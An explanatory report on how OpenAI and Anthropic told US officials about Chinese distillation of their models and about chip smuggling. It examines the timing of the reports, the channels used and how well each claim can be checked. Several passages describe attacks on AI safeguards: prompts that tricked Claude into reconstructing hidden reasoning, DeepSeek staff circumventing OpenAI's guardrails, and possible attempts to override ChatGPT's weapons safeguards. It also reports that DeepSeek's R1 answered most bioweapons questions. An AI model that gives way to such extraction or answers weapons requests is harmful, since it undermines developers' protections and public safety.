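# How US AI developers report foreign rivals' model copying and chip smuggling to Washington

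## What are distillation and chip smuggling, and how do companies report them to Washington?

Since January 2025, the American AI developers OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) have told US officials and congressional committees that Chinese companies copy their models. They say the copying is done through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has also pressed the government over chip smuggling, in which advanced chips reach China in breach of US trade rules. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers they accuse and ask the government for policies that would hold those developers back.

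### How distillation works

A large language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. Companies count alleged copying in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its reply.

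To distil a model, a developer first writes prompts that call on the skills it wants, or has software write them by the thousand, and sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher"). It collects the replies and discards the poor ones. Then it trains its own weaker model (the "student") on the rest. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's reply, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

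loss(θ) = −Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In words, the student learns to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given everything that came before it. At no point does the developer see the teacher's weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, stressed that nobody can steal a whole model this way; distillation lets a developer shorten or skip certain phases of training. (Helen Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

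Google researchers introduced the technique under the name "distillation" in 2015. In their version, a student model learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible outputs, which carries more information than the single output the teacher produces. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who works on open models, separates this narrower technical meaning from today's everyday one, which covers any training on a stronger model's outputs. The difference matters in practice because an outside customer of a closed model ordinarily receives only text, not these probabilities.

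The simplest use of that text is to train a model to imitate the answers. Stanford's Alpaca, a 2023 academic project, used 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, according to Lambert.

A developer can also imitate reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer; *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines it as a sequence of intermediate steps and a final answer. A student trained on traces sees how the teacher reached its result. Traces also give the student much more text per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, an open reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in Lambert's table, or more than 8,000 tokens per prompt, compared with fewer than 200 for Alpaca. Many US developers hide their models' traces to make this kind of copying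 harder, as OpenAI did with o1, its first reasoning model, but this is only a partial defence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The company traced these prompts to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such prompts produce a plausible reconstruction rather than the hidden trace, but a student can still train on it.

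In grading, the student model writes its own answers instead of copying the teacher's. The teacher scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely (a form of reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a strong grader is useful when work is hard to check. A simple program can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has converted a whole codebase into another programming language with every connected feature intact. CNAS also counts using a strong model to sort good training data from bad as distillation, so the everyday meaning of the word is now rather broad.

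### Permission, terms of use and theft

Developers routinely distil their own models because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Google makes its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 by using one model as both teacher and student, so that the model with a hint taught the same model without it. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. Academics distil commercial models too, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this as long as they do not build commercial competitors. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying, but began by calling distillation a "legitimate and useful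 technique".

The dispute is therefore over whether the developer had permission to use the model's output this way. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers bars them from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, apart from a defined "Permitted Exception", and its *Europe Terms of Use* put a similar ban on consumers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or train competing models. Anthropic also sells no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer has to use a reseller or a disguised account to get Claude's answers, whether or not it trains on them.

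The accusing companies and US agencies call this conduct "malicious" distillation, "distillation attacks" or, most often in policy papers, adversarial distillation. The last term means distilling a company's model against its terms of use, often through disguised accounts. CNAS defines it more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction at scale for the benefit of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction, so the same conduct by an American company falls outside the definition. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk acknowledged on the witness stand that his American company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

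It is doubtful that any of this amounts to theft under current US law. Breaking a developer's terms of service is a breach of contract. Sokhansanj argues that copyright does not fit, because an AI system cannot be an author and distillation does not copy a model's code. Trade secret law also fits badly, since anyone with an account can get the model's replies. He considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, more promising. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, an ordinary breach of terms generally does not violate the Act, but using false accounts and borrowed credentials to get around a ban might. On this reading, anything unlawful in a distillation campaign would lie in the disguised access rather than in training on the outputs.

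The disguise also creates the main difficulty in proving who is responsible. A company that sees suspicious traffic must use account and network data to infer which organisation is behind it, a step called attribution. The clues include payment methods, internet addresses, the wording of prompts and the timing of requests across accounts. Nearly all of them are in the logs of the accusing company or of the cloud providers that resell its models. The purpose of the traffic is even harder to establish. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, noted that OpenAI might struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

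### Chips and export controls

Training and running large AI models takes many specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and a developer with more of them can train larger models and serve more customers. Export controls are the US rules on which advanced chips may be sold to which countries. From October 2022 sellers needed a federal licence to ship the most advanced chips to China, and the government's default was to refuse it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review for some of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The broader Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and most of it formally ended in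 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Smuggling means getting controlled chips into China without the required licence, typically through a buyer in a third country who conceals where they are going. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common measure) through 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, without bringing any into China. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for chips that they know will go into data centres providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

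If Chinese developers can use distillation to copy capabilities from American models, they need less computing power to keep up. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the practice could undercut US chip controls. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress under the controls does not show that they fail, because much of that progress comes from American models and large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. On this view, a report of copying is also a reason to keep restricting chips. An AI developer can draw on its own records to report distillation, but smuggling involves other companies' goods, and chip makers, distributors, customs officers and prosecutors have the first-hand evidence.

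### The channels to government

Companies report distillation and chip smuggling to Washington through several channels, and the channel determines who can test their claims. The usual channels don't require an oath, though a congressional committee can put witnesses under oath at a hearing.

| Channel | Who sees it | Under oath? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | The officials or staff in the room | Not normally | Agencies can compare it with their own intelligence, mostly out of public view |
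| Letter to a committee | Members and staff; everyone, if somebody publishes or leaks it | No | Staff can ask for documents, but need not |
| Comment on a rule | Anyone, apart from confidential business information | No | Agency staff weigh it; opponents can file comments of their own |
| Answer to a White House request for information | Usually anyone, once the government publishes it | No | Nobody as a matter of routine |
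| Public post aimed at lawmakers | Anyone | No | Journalists and researchers, as far as the published evidence allows |

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, even without an oath, to lie to a federal agency about a point that matters. The same applies to lying to Congress when a committee is conducting an investigation or review. The statute covers only deliberate falsehoods, so a company that attributes traffic to the wrong organisation in good faith commits no offence. A company also has wide freedom to choose which true facts to include in an ordinary letter or post.

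Briefings leave the least public information. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. He gave no details, Nolan reported, and OpenAI declined to supply any, so the public could not check his claim or the company's evidence. Some private contact is more technical. Anthropic says that it passes indicators of distillation to "relevant authorities", other AI companies and cloud providers.

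In February 2026 OpenAI put its claim in writing in a letter to members of the House China committee (a House of Representatives select committee on strategic competition with China's ruling Communist Party). Defense One (2026) quoted the company as saying it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Committees can also investigate further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee said that, in a joint investigation of Chinese models that year, they sent document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) and reviewed internal records on the adoption of Chinese models. Their list of methods describes the leading AI developers as companies they "consulted", a role closer to that of an expert adviser than a witness whose files will be reviewed.

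Public comments and responses to government requests for information are the most open of the formal channels, and they mainly concern policy. The chip rule of November 2026 took effect immediately but allows 60 days for public comment. Morrison Foerster advised affected businesses to consider raising concerns through that process or through "agency engagement", either directly or through trade associations. The public file will therefore hold only part of what the government hears. In early 2025, the White House asked what a national AI plan should contain, and OpenAI and Anthropic both responded. Such documents present factual claims alongside policy requests, so readers can see what a company wanted when it made a claim.

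When a company reports through a public post, it controls the timing, the wording and which evidence to include. Anthropic's February 2026 post called for action by industry, policymakers and "the global AI community", gave counts of exchanges and accounts, and paraphrased a typical prompt. It did not include the underlying logs. Publishing them could compromise customers' privacy and teach evaders how the company finds them, but without the logs outsiders cannot repeat the attribution.

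### Rival reports and self-reports

All the cases so far are rival reports, in which a developer tells the government about the conduct of a competitor or a foreign actor. In a self-report, a developer tells the government about its own breach, error or safety failure. A report can have elements of both. When Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it also disclosed that those accounts had got past its checks. The announcement is still a rival report, because it presents the episode as others' misconduct and asks for a response directed at them.

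A company's reports about its rivals and about its own failures can both be useful to a government, and a company may be right about a rival even when it benefits from saying so. Toner told the Senate that companies release information about how fast AI is advancing at their own discretion, "on the timeline and in the format that they find most convenient". If that discretion extends to misconduct and failure, officials will hear a lot about some dangers and little about others. To find out whether developers report most readily when disclosure hurts a competitor and supports a policy they want, one has to compare how soon after discovery the same company made each kind of report, how much detail it gave, whether a law or a journalist forced it, and what the company asked for in return.

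## What did OpenAI tell officials about DeepSeek, and when?

Little is public about what OpenAI told officials about DeepSeek. The record consists of press statements and a closed-door meeting in January 2025, a few passages quoted in an April 2025 congressional report, and a February 2026 memo. The activity OpenAI complained about dates back to autumn 2024.

### Microsoft's discovery in autumn 2024

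Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, noticed the problem first. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API and believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The two companies investigated accounts they believed were DeepSeek's and cut off their access on suspicion of distillation, according to a Financial Times story that also ran as Report.az's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model*.

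Both news stories rely on unnamed people for these events, and Microsoft declined to comment. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many accounts or exchanges were involved, and they gave no date more exact than "the fall". They also left open whether the group had broken OpenAI's terms of service or had been getting around its limits on how much data a customer can take.

Microsoft's role matters because it was reportedly the only outside company that saw the traffic. It had invested heavily in OpenAI, so it was hardly neutral, but its incentives were mixed. CNAS notes that the big cloud providers, including Microsoft, also offer DeepSeek's open-weight models to their customers.

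### OpenAI's statements in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. The company said R1 rivalled or beat leading American models on a range of tests and had cost a fraction as much to build. On 27 January technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value, including $589 billion at Nvidia.

OpenAI began commenting publicly straight afterwards. On the Tuesday, Sacks made his claim about "substantial evidence" on Fox News. OpenAI responded that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", and promised to share information as it learned more. It used a firmer word, "evidence", with the Financial Times, as Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) noted. OpenAI's reply to Sacks did not mention that it had already closed accounts on the same suspicion. A company can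 reasonably block an account on less evidence than it would want for a public accusation, but a reader of that reply could easily have thought the suspicion was new.

OpenAI also said that week that Chinese companies were "constantly" trying to get at US models, and that it was "critically important that we are working closely with the U.S. government" to protect the most capable ones, according to Pakistan Today's *OpenAI seeks U.S. partnership to prevent AI technology leaks* (2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* paraphrased this to mean that OpenAI was already working closely with the government. But OpenAI's sentence begins "We believe as we go forward", so it could describe existing cooperation or a hope for more of it.

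On Thursday 30 January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to officials from Congress and the White House at a closed-door gathering in Washington. He told them that DeepSeek's rise showed "it's a really good thing" to press on with a $100 billion infrastructure venture between OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Urges US to Support AI Investment After DeepSeek* (2025). It is unclear whether he also raised copying. Doing so would have helped his case for investment, because if DeepSeek had got much of its capability from OpenAI's models, its low costs would be weaker evidence that developers could do without huge data centres.

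On 10 February, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Bloomberg Television that the company had "seen some evidence" and was still reviewing it. He gave no details of what OpenAI had discussed with government officials, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Government Officials Discuss DeepSeek Development*.

Outsiders could check almost nothing in these statements because OpenAI did not publish a sample prompt, a count of exchanges or an explanation of how it had connected the accounts with DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, but has since denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek had written openly about a different kind of distillation, in which it used R1's outputs to train other developers' open models. That did not require OpenAI's permission, and it is easy to confuse with the conduct OpenAI alleged.

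### The gap between detection and the first word to government

"The fall" could mean any time from late September to about 20 December 2024. The earliest public sign that anyone in government knew of the copying is Sacks's interview on 28 January 2025, between five and a half weeks and a little over four months later. Sacks did not say where he got his information. He said he didn't think OpenAI was "very happy about this", which suggests contact with the company but could have been a guess. Altman's meeting on 30 January is the first discussion of DeepSeek between OpenAI and officials that has a known date.

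OpenAI took longer to provide a written account. It answered the White House's request for ideas on AI policy in March 2025, and by 16 April the House China committee had a letter from the company describing what DeepSeek's employees had done. OpenAI therefore gave Congress a specific written accusation no later than four to seven months after Microsoft's discovery.

Sacks spoke only eight days after R1's release. Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI began raising its concerns privately shortly after R1 came out (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2026), which also suggests that the release was the trigger. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI suspected a breach strongly enough to close accounts, but started warning officials only when the suspected culprit had a product that threatened its business.

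There are innocent explanations for this. No law required OpenAI to tell the government that a customer had broken its terms. Toner classes distillation with the many other kinds of misuse that AI providers try to detect, such as scams and cyberattacks, and a company would not normally report each case to the White House. In autumn 2024 OpenAI also could not know whether the data would help produce a serious competitor. But these explanations still imply that OpenAI reported the breach only because R1 succeeded.

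An earlier private briefing would change this timeline. The Biden administration left office the day R1 appeared, so OpenAI might have told officials who were gone by the time journalists started asking. No public account mentions such a briefing. OpenAI also had access to the new administration, since a photograph in Michigan Public's *Q&A* (2025) shows Altman with President Trump in the Roosevelt Room on 21 January.

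### OpenAI's letter and "DeepSeek Unmasked"

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (the House China committee) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a short bipartisan report. The committee found that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China and that its answers follow Chinese censorship. It also found that DeepSeek had very probably distilled US models and appeared to rely on Nvidia chips, many of them restricted. OpenAI's letter supports the distillation finding, and the report quotes four sentences from the letter.

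OpenAI wrote that, according to its own review, DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". Such outputs would have been valuable to a developer building a reasoning model. Nolan pointed out that o1's visible step-by-step answers might be enough to help train a rival, even without its hidden traces. Confirming OpenAI's claim would require its logs, to show that someone got past the guardrails, and its account data, to show that this person worked for DeepSeek.

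OpenAI also wrote that R1's reasoning structures and phrase patterns resembled those of its own models. This is the most testable claim in the letter, because anyone can download R1 and read its reasoning traces. However, outsiders can't compare them with o1's traces, which OpenAI does not release. They can compare R1's output with the text ChatGPT shows its users, but a resemblance would not show how it arose. By 2024 the web contained a great deal of text written by ChatGPT, so a developer who collected web pages for training would have picked some of it up without using an OpenAI account.

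According to the letter, DeepSeek employees had also used OpenAI's models to "grade model responses and filter and transform training data". These uses leave fewer traces in the finished model than copied answers do, because the grader's phrases need not appear in it. The evidence for these uses, too, would be in OpenAI's records. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek had "likely" used other developers' leading open-source models to make synthetic data.

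The committee also reported OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek, not an American lab, was the first company to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that began with o1. Outsiders can look up release dates, but cannot tell from them whether a developer copied OpenAI's outputs or worked out the method itself once o1 had shown it was possible.

The committee also wrote that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases and bought "dozens of accounts" through a network of international banking channels. It gave no footnote and did not say which company's accounts it meant. CyberScoop was more careful and attributed these claims to US industry leaders. One year later, in testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, estimated that the early effort involved "a few accounts" and a few thousand data samples,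 based on DeepSeek's R1 paper. Microsoft's researchers had reportedly seen "a large amount of data". These descriptions may refer to different episodes, but outsiders cannot reconcile them without a figure from OpenAI.

The committee reached its conclusion after meeting with industry leaders, who said they had "high confidence" that the copying had occurred. Its report opens with a statement from an unnamed US AI executive that America's AI lead over China was closer to three months than eighteen. DeepSeek's competitors therefore provided the sense of urgency and much of the case on distillation. The committee cited OpenAI's letter only as "on file with the Select Committee", so the public can read only the part it quoted.

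The wording of the finding changed from one page to the next and again in the press releases. The committee's Republican majority announced the report in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The Democratic minority published its own announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the same day.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | How certain? | What kind of wrong? |
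|---|---|---|---|
| Section heading in the report | "Potential Unauthorized Distillation" | Possible | Lack of permission |
| Main text of the report | "highly likely that DeepSeek used model distillation techniques" | Highly likely | Breach of terms of service |
| Summary of the report | "highly likely that DeepSeek used unlawful model distillation techniques" | Highly likely | Breach of law |
| Minority press release | "was likely trained using material unlawfully obtained" | Likely | Breach of law |
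| Majority press release | "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" | Certain | Breach of law |

The majority's release dropped the hedge. Chairman John Moolenaar said in it that "we now know" DeepSeek had exploited US models. At least as important, the committee treated a breach of OpenAI's terms as a breach of law. It quoted the terms of use to show that they forbid training competing models, but it named no statute that DeepSeek had broken by distilling. OpenAI itself, in the quoted sentences, described what DeepSeek's employees did without calling any of it illegal.

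### The committee's findings on chips

*DeepSeek Unmasked* also made a claim about DeepSeek's hardware, in addition to the copying claim. For the hardware claim, the committee cited company filings, press reports and an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, but no AI developer. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

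The committee described tens of thousands of these as chips "currently restricted" from export to China, but most of the chips on the list were once legal to sell there. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until autumn 2022, and it designed the H800 to comply with that year's rules, which the government tightened in 2023. The H20, which made up half of the total, needed no licence until the Trump administration told Nvidia on 15 April 2025 that it would require one, according to Tech Policy Press. That was the day before publication, and the committee's recommendations still call for controls on the H20. The 10,000 H100s are the hardest to explain as legally obtained. In its press release, the majority turned the estimate of what DeepSeek owned into a claim that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using" more than 60,000 chips.

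The committee suggested that restricted chips might have reached China through Singapore. Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales rose steeply after the export controls began while China's share fell, yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Chinese customers may have been buying through Singapore and diverting the goods, but multinational companies also bill through Singapore for equipment they use elsewhere, so the figures alone cannot show how much was diverted. The committee also cited the arrest of at least nine people and charges against three, which it said concerned illegal exports to DeepSeek. The headline of the Reuters story in its footnote refers more cautiously to a fraud case that media had linked to Nvidia chips.

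The House Select Committee on the CCP then wrote to Nvidia to ask about its sales to China and Southeast Asia, and Nvidia handed over documents. In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the committee wrote that these showed how Nvidia's support had "allowed DeepSeek to dramatically improve R1". Technical support for a customer is not smuggling, and the records do not establish how DeepSeek got its chips. Still, the committee could compare its suspicions with Nvidia's internal documents, whereas on distillation it published OpenAI's summary of OpenAI's own review.

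Eight of the ten remedies in the committee's first recommendation concern export controls, from a bigger enforcement budget to location checks built into chips. One would have a federal agency write security standards to protect AI developers against distillation and other risks. The other would ban the government from buying Chinese AI models.

### The memo of 12 February 2026

OpenAI sent the committee a second written account ten months later, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Mahmood. Bloomberg obtained the memo and hosts a full copy, which Toner linked to in her Senate testimony. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI had released the memo publicly. OpenAI declined to comment on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims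 China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

The accusation in April 2025 concerned how DeepSeek had made R1. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models for R1's successor, using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" finding ways around its access restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from US models automatically. The News, which carried Reuters' account, quoted both passages.

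The disguise makes the attribution harder to assess. A request that arrives through an intermediary may carry the intermediary's details instead of the customer's. OpenAI could still have identified DeepSeek's staff from other clues in its logs, but an outsider would need to see the evidence for that link, and OpenAI had the same reasons as Anthropic not to disclose it.

OpenAI did explain in general terms how it looks for distillation. According to Semafor's July 2026 summary of the memo, it uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who score the models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These signs do not reveal who the customer is, and they also catch some honest users. A business testing a chatbot, for example, may score thousands of replies. Toner warned that measures against distillation are likely to flag some legitimate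 activity.

The memo also lacks the sort of numbers that Anthropic published eleven days later. Toner called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those from the leading US companies. CNAS used figures from Anthropic and Google, but none from OpenAI, to estimate how much text Chinese developers had extracted. It still treated all three companies' reports as confirming the campaigns "with high confidence", and it took the idea that Chinese distillation had become a "maturing ecosystem" from OpenAI's memo.

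OpenAI also reported suspicious activity by developers other than DeepSeek. It wrote that most of the suspicious activity on its platform came from China, and some from Russia. It described behaviour consistent with distillation by "several major Chinese LLM providers", as Mahmood quoted it, and by some university laboratories. Outsiders cannot check these proportions, which are also hard to interpret because OpenAI, like Anthropic, does not offer its services in China. Even harmless Chinese use therefore comes through disguised accounts, which attract suspicion, while an American competitor could distil OpenAI's models through an ordinary business account. Google's threat researchers, who published on the same day, described attempts by private companies "all over the world" to extract Gemini's abilities, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

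OpenAI acknowledged in the memo that distillation has legitimate uses and said that it objects to "imitation frontier AI models". It also warned lawmakers about safety, arguing that Chinese developers were "cutting corners" and that a model distilled in secret could lack the original's safeguards and give dangerous answers in high-risk fields. FDD reported that the memo also described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

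The mechanism is plausible, since a developer who wants skill at coding has no need to collect the teacher model's refusals. Just Security cites academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training while leaving much of its ability intact, and notes that the original safeguards may not carry over if someone then releases the student model openly. This is the argument in the memo that outsiders can best check, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and count how often they answer requests that they should refuse. A poor result would show that the model is unsafe, but not that distillation was the cause, since DeepSeek could also have done little safety training of its own.

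OpenAI sent the memo five days before the Lunar New Year, when it would get attention. Observers expected a major new DeepSeek model within months, and several other Chinese companies were preparing releases around the holiday. Aigazine reported that OpenAI told lawmakers to expect these new models. Members who had read the memo would probably see a strong Chinese result as a sign of copying before anyone had examined the model. That would prepare them usefully if OpenAI was right, and it would protect OpenAI's reputation even if it was wrong. FDD's summary dates the activity only to "the past year", so it is impossible to tell how quickly OpenAI reported what it had seen.

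OpenAI also admitted in the memo that the copying had continued despite its year of work to strengthen its defences. The admission helped its case, since a company that could stop distillation on its own would have little reason to involve Congress.

### What officials did with the claim

Moolenaar responded to the memo by saying that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", though his committee's finding was still only that such copying was "highly likely".

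On 16 April 2026, exactly a year after *DeepSeek Unmasked*, Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated the claims about R1. His footnote cites two news stories from 29 January 2025: a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's own investigation and Nolan's article on Sacks's remark. Judging by what the stories were about, neither reporter had a separate source of evidence about DeepSeek's training, so the committee was hearing OpenAI's claim again through the press. Mahmood did offer one observation that didn't depend on OpenAI's records: V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on a lot of ChatGPT output from the web.

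Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings. These focused on the companies' newest models and their implications for cybersecurity, but a committee aide said they also touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Staff with clearances could have pressed OpenAI there for the evidence missing from its public statements, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

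In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the public had good reason to care about distillation, but that solving it was ultimately "a technical question", Semafor reported. He said OpenAI had systems in place to prevent it. Five months earlier, the company had told Congress that the copying was continuing despite those systems.

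## What did Anthropic tell officials about chip smuggling?

Anthropic raised chip smuggling with the US government in two public documents in the spring of 2025. Its response to the White House's request for ideas on AI policy treated smuggling as a risk and gave no examples. Its later comment on the Diffusion Rule, which it wanted to keep, described specific cases, all taken from press and research reports. OpenAI's letter about DeepSeek, by contrast, described activity that OpenAI said it had found in its own systems.

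### The requests of March and April 2025

In its answer of 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) made four requests about chips. It asked for controls on the H20, which Nvidia sold to China and which Anthropic considered very good at generating text, an important step in training reasoning models. It asked that countries at high risk of smuggling be required to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked the government to lower the limit on orders that need no licence, and to give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Anthropic gave smuggling as the reason for the agreements and the lowered limit, but cited no case of it.

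Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic reported that in its own tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear. Anthropic offered no comparable findings about chips.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) followed on 29 April, just over two weeks before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 would face few restrictions, while most other countries were in Tier 2 and would face limits on how many chips they could buy. Tier 3 was for adversaries such as China and Russia. Tier 2 included Singapore, India, Poland and Switzerland, according to Combs's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*.

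A buyer in a Tier 2 country could still order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and such orders did not count towards the caps. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post published the day after the comment, Anthropic warned that a smuggler could avoid scrutiny by placing several orders just under the limit. Anthropic wanted the government's End-User Review Committee to choose a new limit after weighing the smuggling risk against the burden on ordinary trade, and did not propose a figure itself.

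| Subject | Answer to the White House, 6 March | Comment on the Diffusion Rule, 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chip | Control it | Praise for the restriction imposed two weeks earlier |
| Country tiers | No change requested | Let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres move tiers and buy more chips |
| Agreements with governments | Require them of high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 US chips | The same, with added measures against remote use of the chips from China |
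| Orders that need no licence | Lower the limit of 1,700 H100s | The same |
| Enforcement | More money for BIS | More money, plus analysts and monitoring |
| Timing | No request | Keep the 15 May start date, even if the government revises the rule |

The passage on the 1,700-chip limit is almost word for word the same in both documents. Anthropic had settled on what it wanted nearly eight weeks before it gave the government any smuggling cases. The cases therefore illustrated existing requests, which is normal in a comment on a rule, where companies argue for a position.

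Anthropic asked for stricter rules, but its proposal on tiers would also have let some countries buy more chips than the rule allowed, provided they controlled where the chips went.

### The evidence in the April comment

The smuggling section of the comment has six footnotes, which cite three technology news sites, a Reuters story, an article in The Information and a report by the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Anthropic cited no records of its own, no supplier and no investigation. Its claims are easier to check than OpenAI's because anyone can look up the sources. But officials learned little from the claims, since BIS has its own investigators and could read the same articles.

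Anthropic's cases vary in quality. It wrote that smugglers had sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million (about $226 each), to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. Anthropic's figures for the 1,700-chip limit put the price of an H100 at roughly $23,500, so the chips in the Korean case were very unlikely to be AI accelerators (the processors that developers use to train and run large models). The scheme also began more than two years before the main controls on AI chips.

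Anthropic's second example was much more relevant. It wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had accused local firms of a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headline of the Reuters story in its footnote mentions a "US servers fraud case" and the sum, but not Nvidia or DeepSeek. Prosecutors in a fraud case have to show that the accused lied to someone, and they could win without showing where the servers ended up. The House China committee had made a similar claim about DeepSeek and Singapore two weeks earlier.

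Anthropic also cited The Information's claim that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. This was its strongest example, because it concerned AI chips and described a trade on a commercial scale.

Under the heading "China has an established history of evading export controls", Anthropic mostly gave figures for what it called stockpiling, which is buying a product before it is banned. China had imported $27.4 billion of chip-making equipment in 2023, and Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s before the government restricted them. Stockpiling was a good reason not to announce a rule months in advance, but it was not evidence of smuggling because it is legal.

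### The "baby bumps" and the "live lobsters"

One sentence in the comment received nearly all the attention. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had used "creative methods to circumvent export controls", such as hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that AI accelerators developed from.) Customs officers did discover both cases, but neither involved chips for training large AI models.

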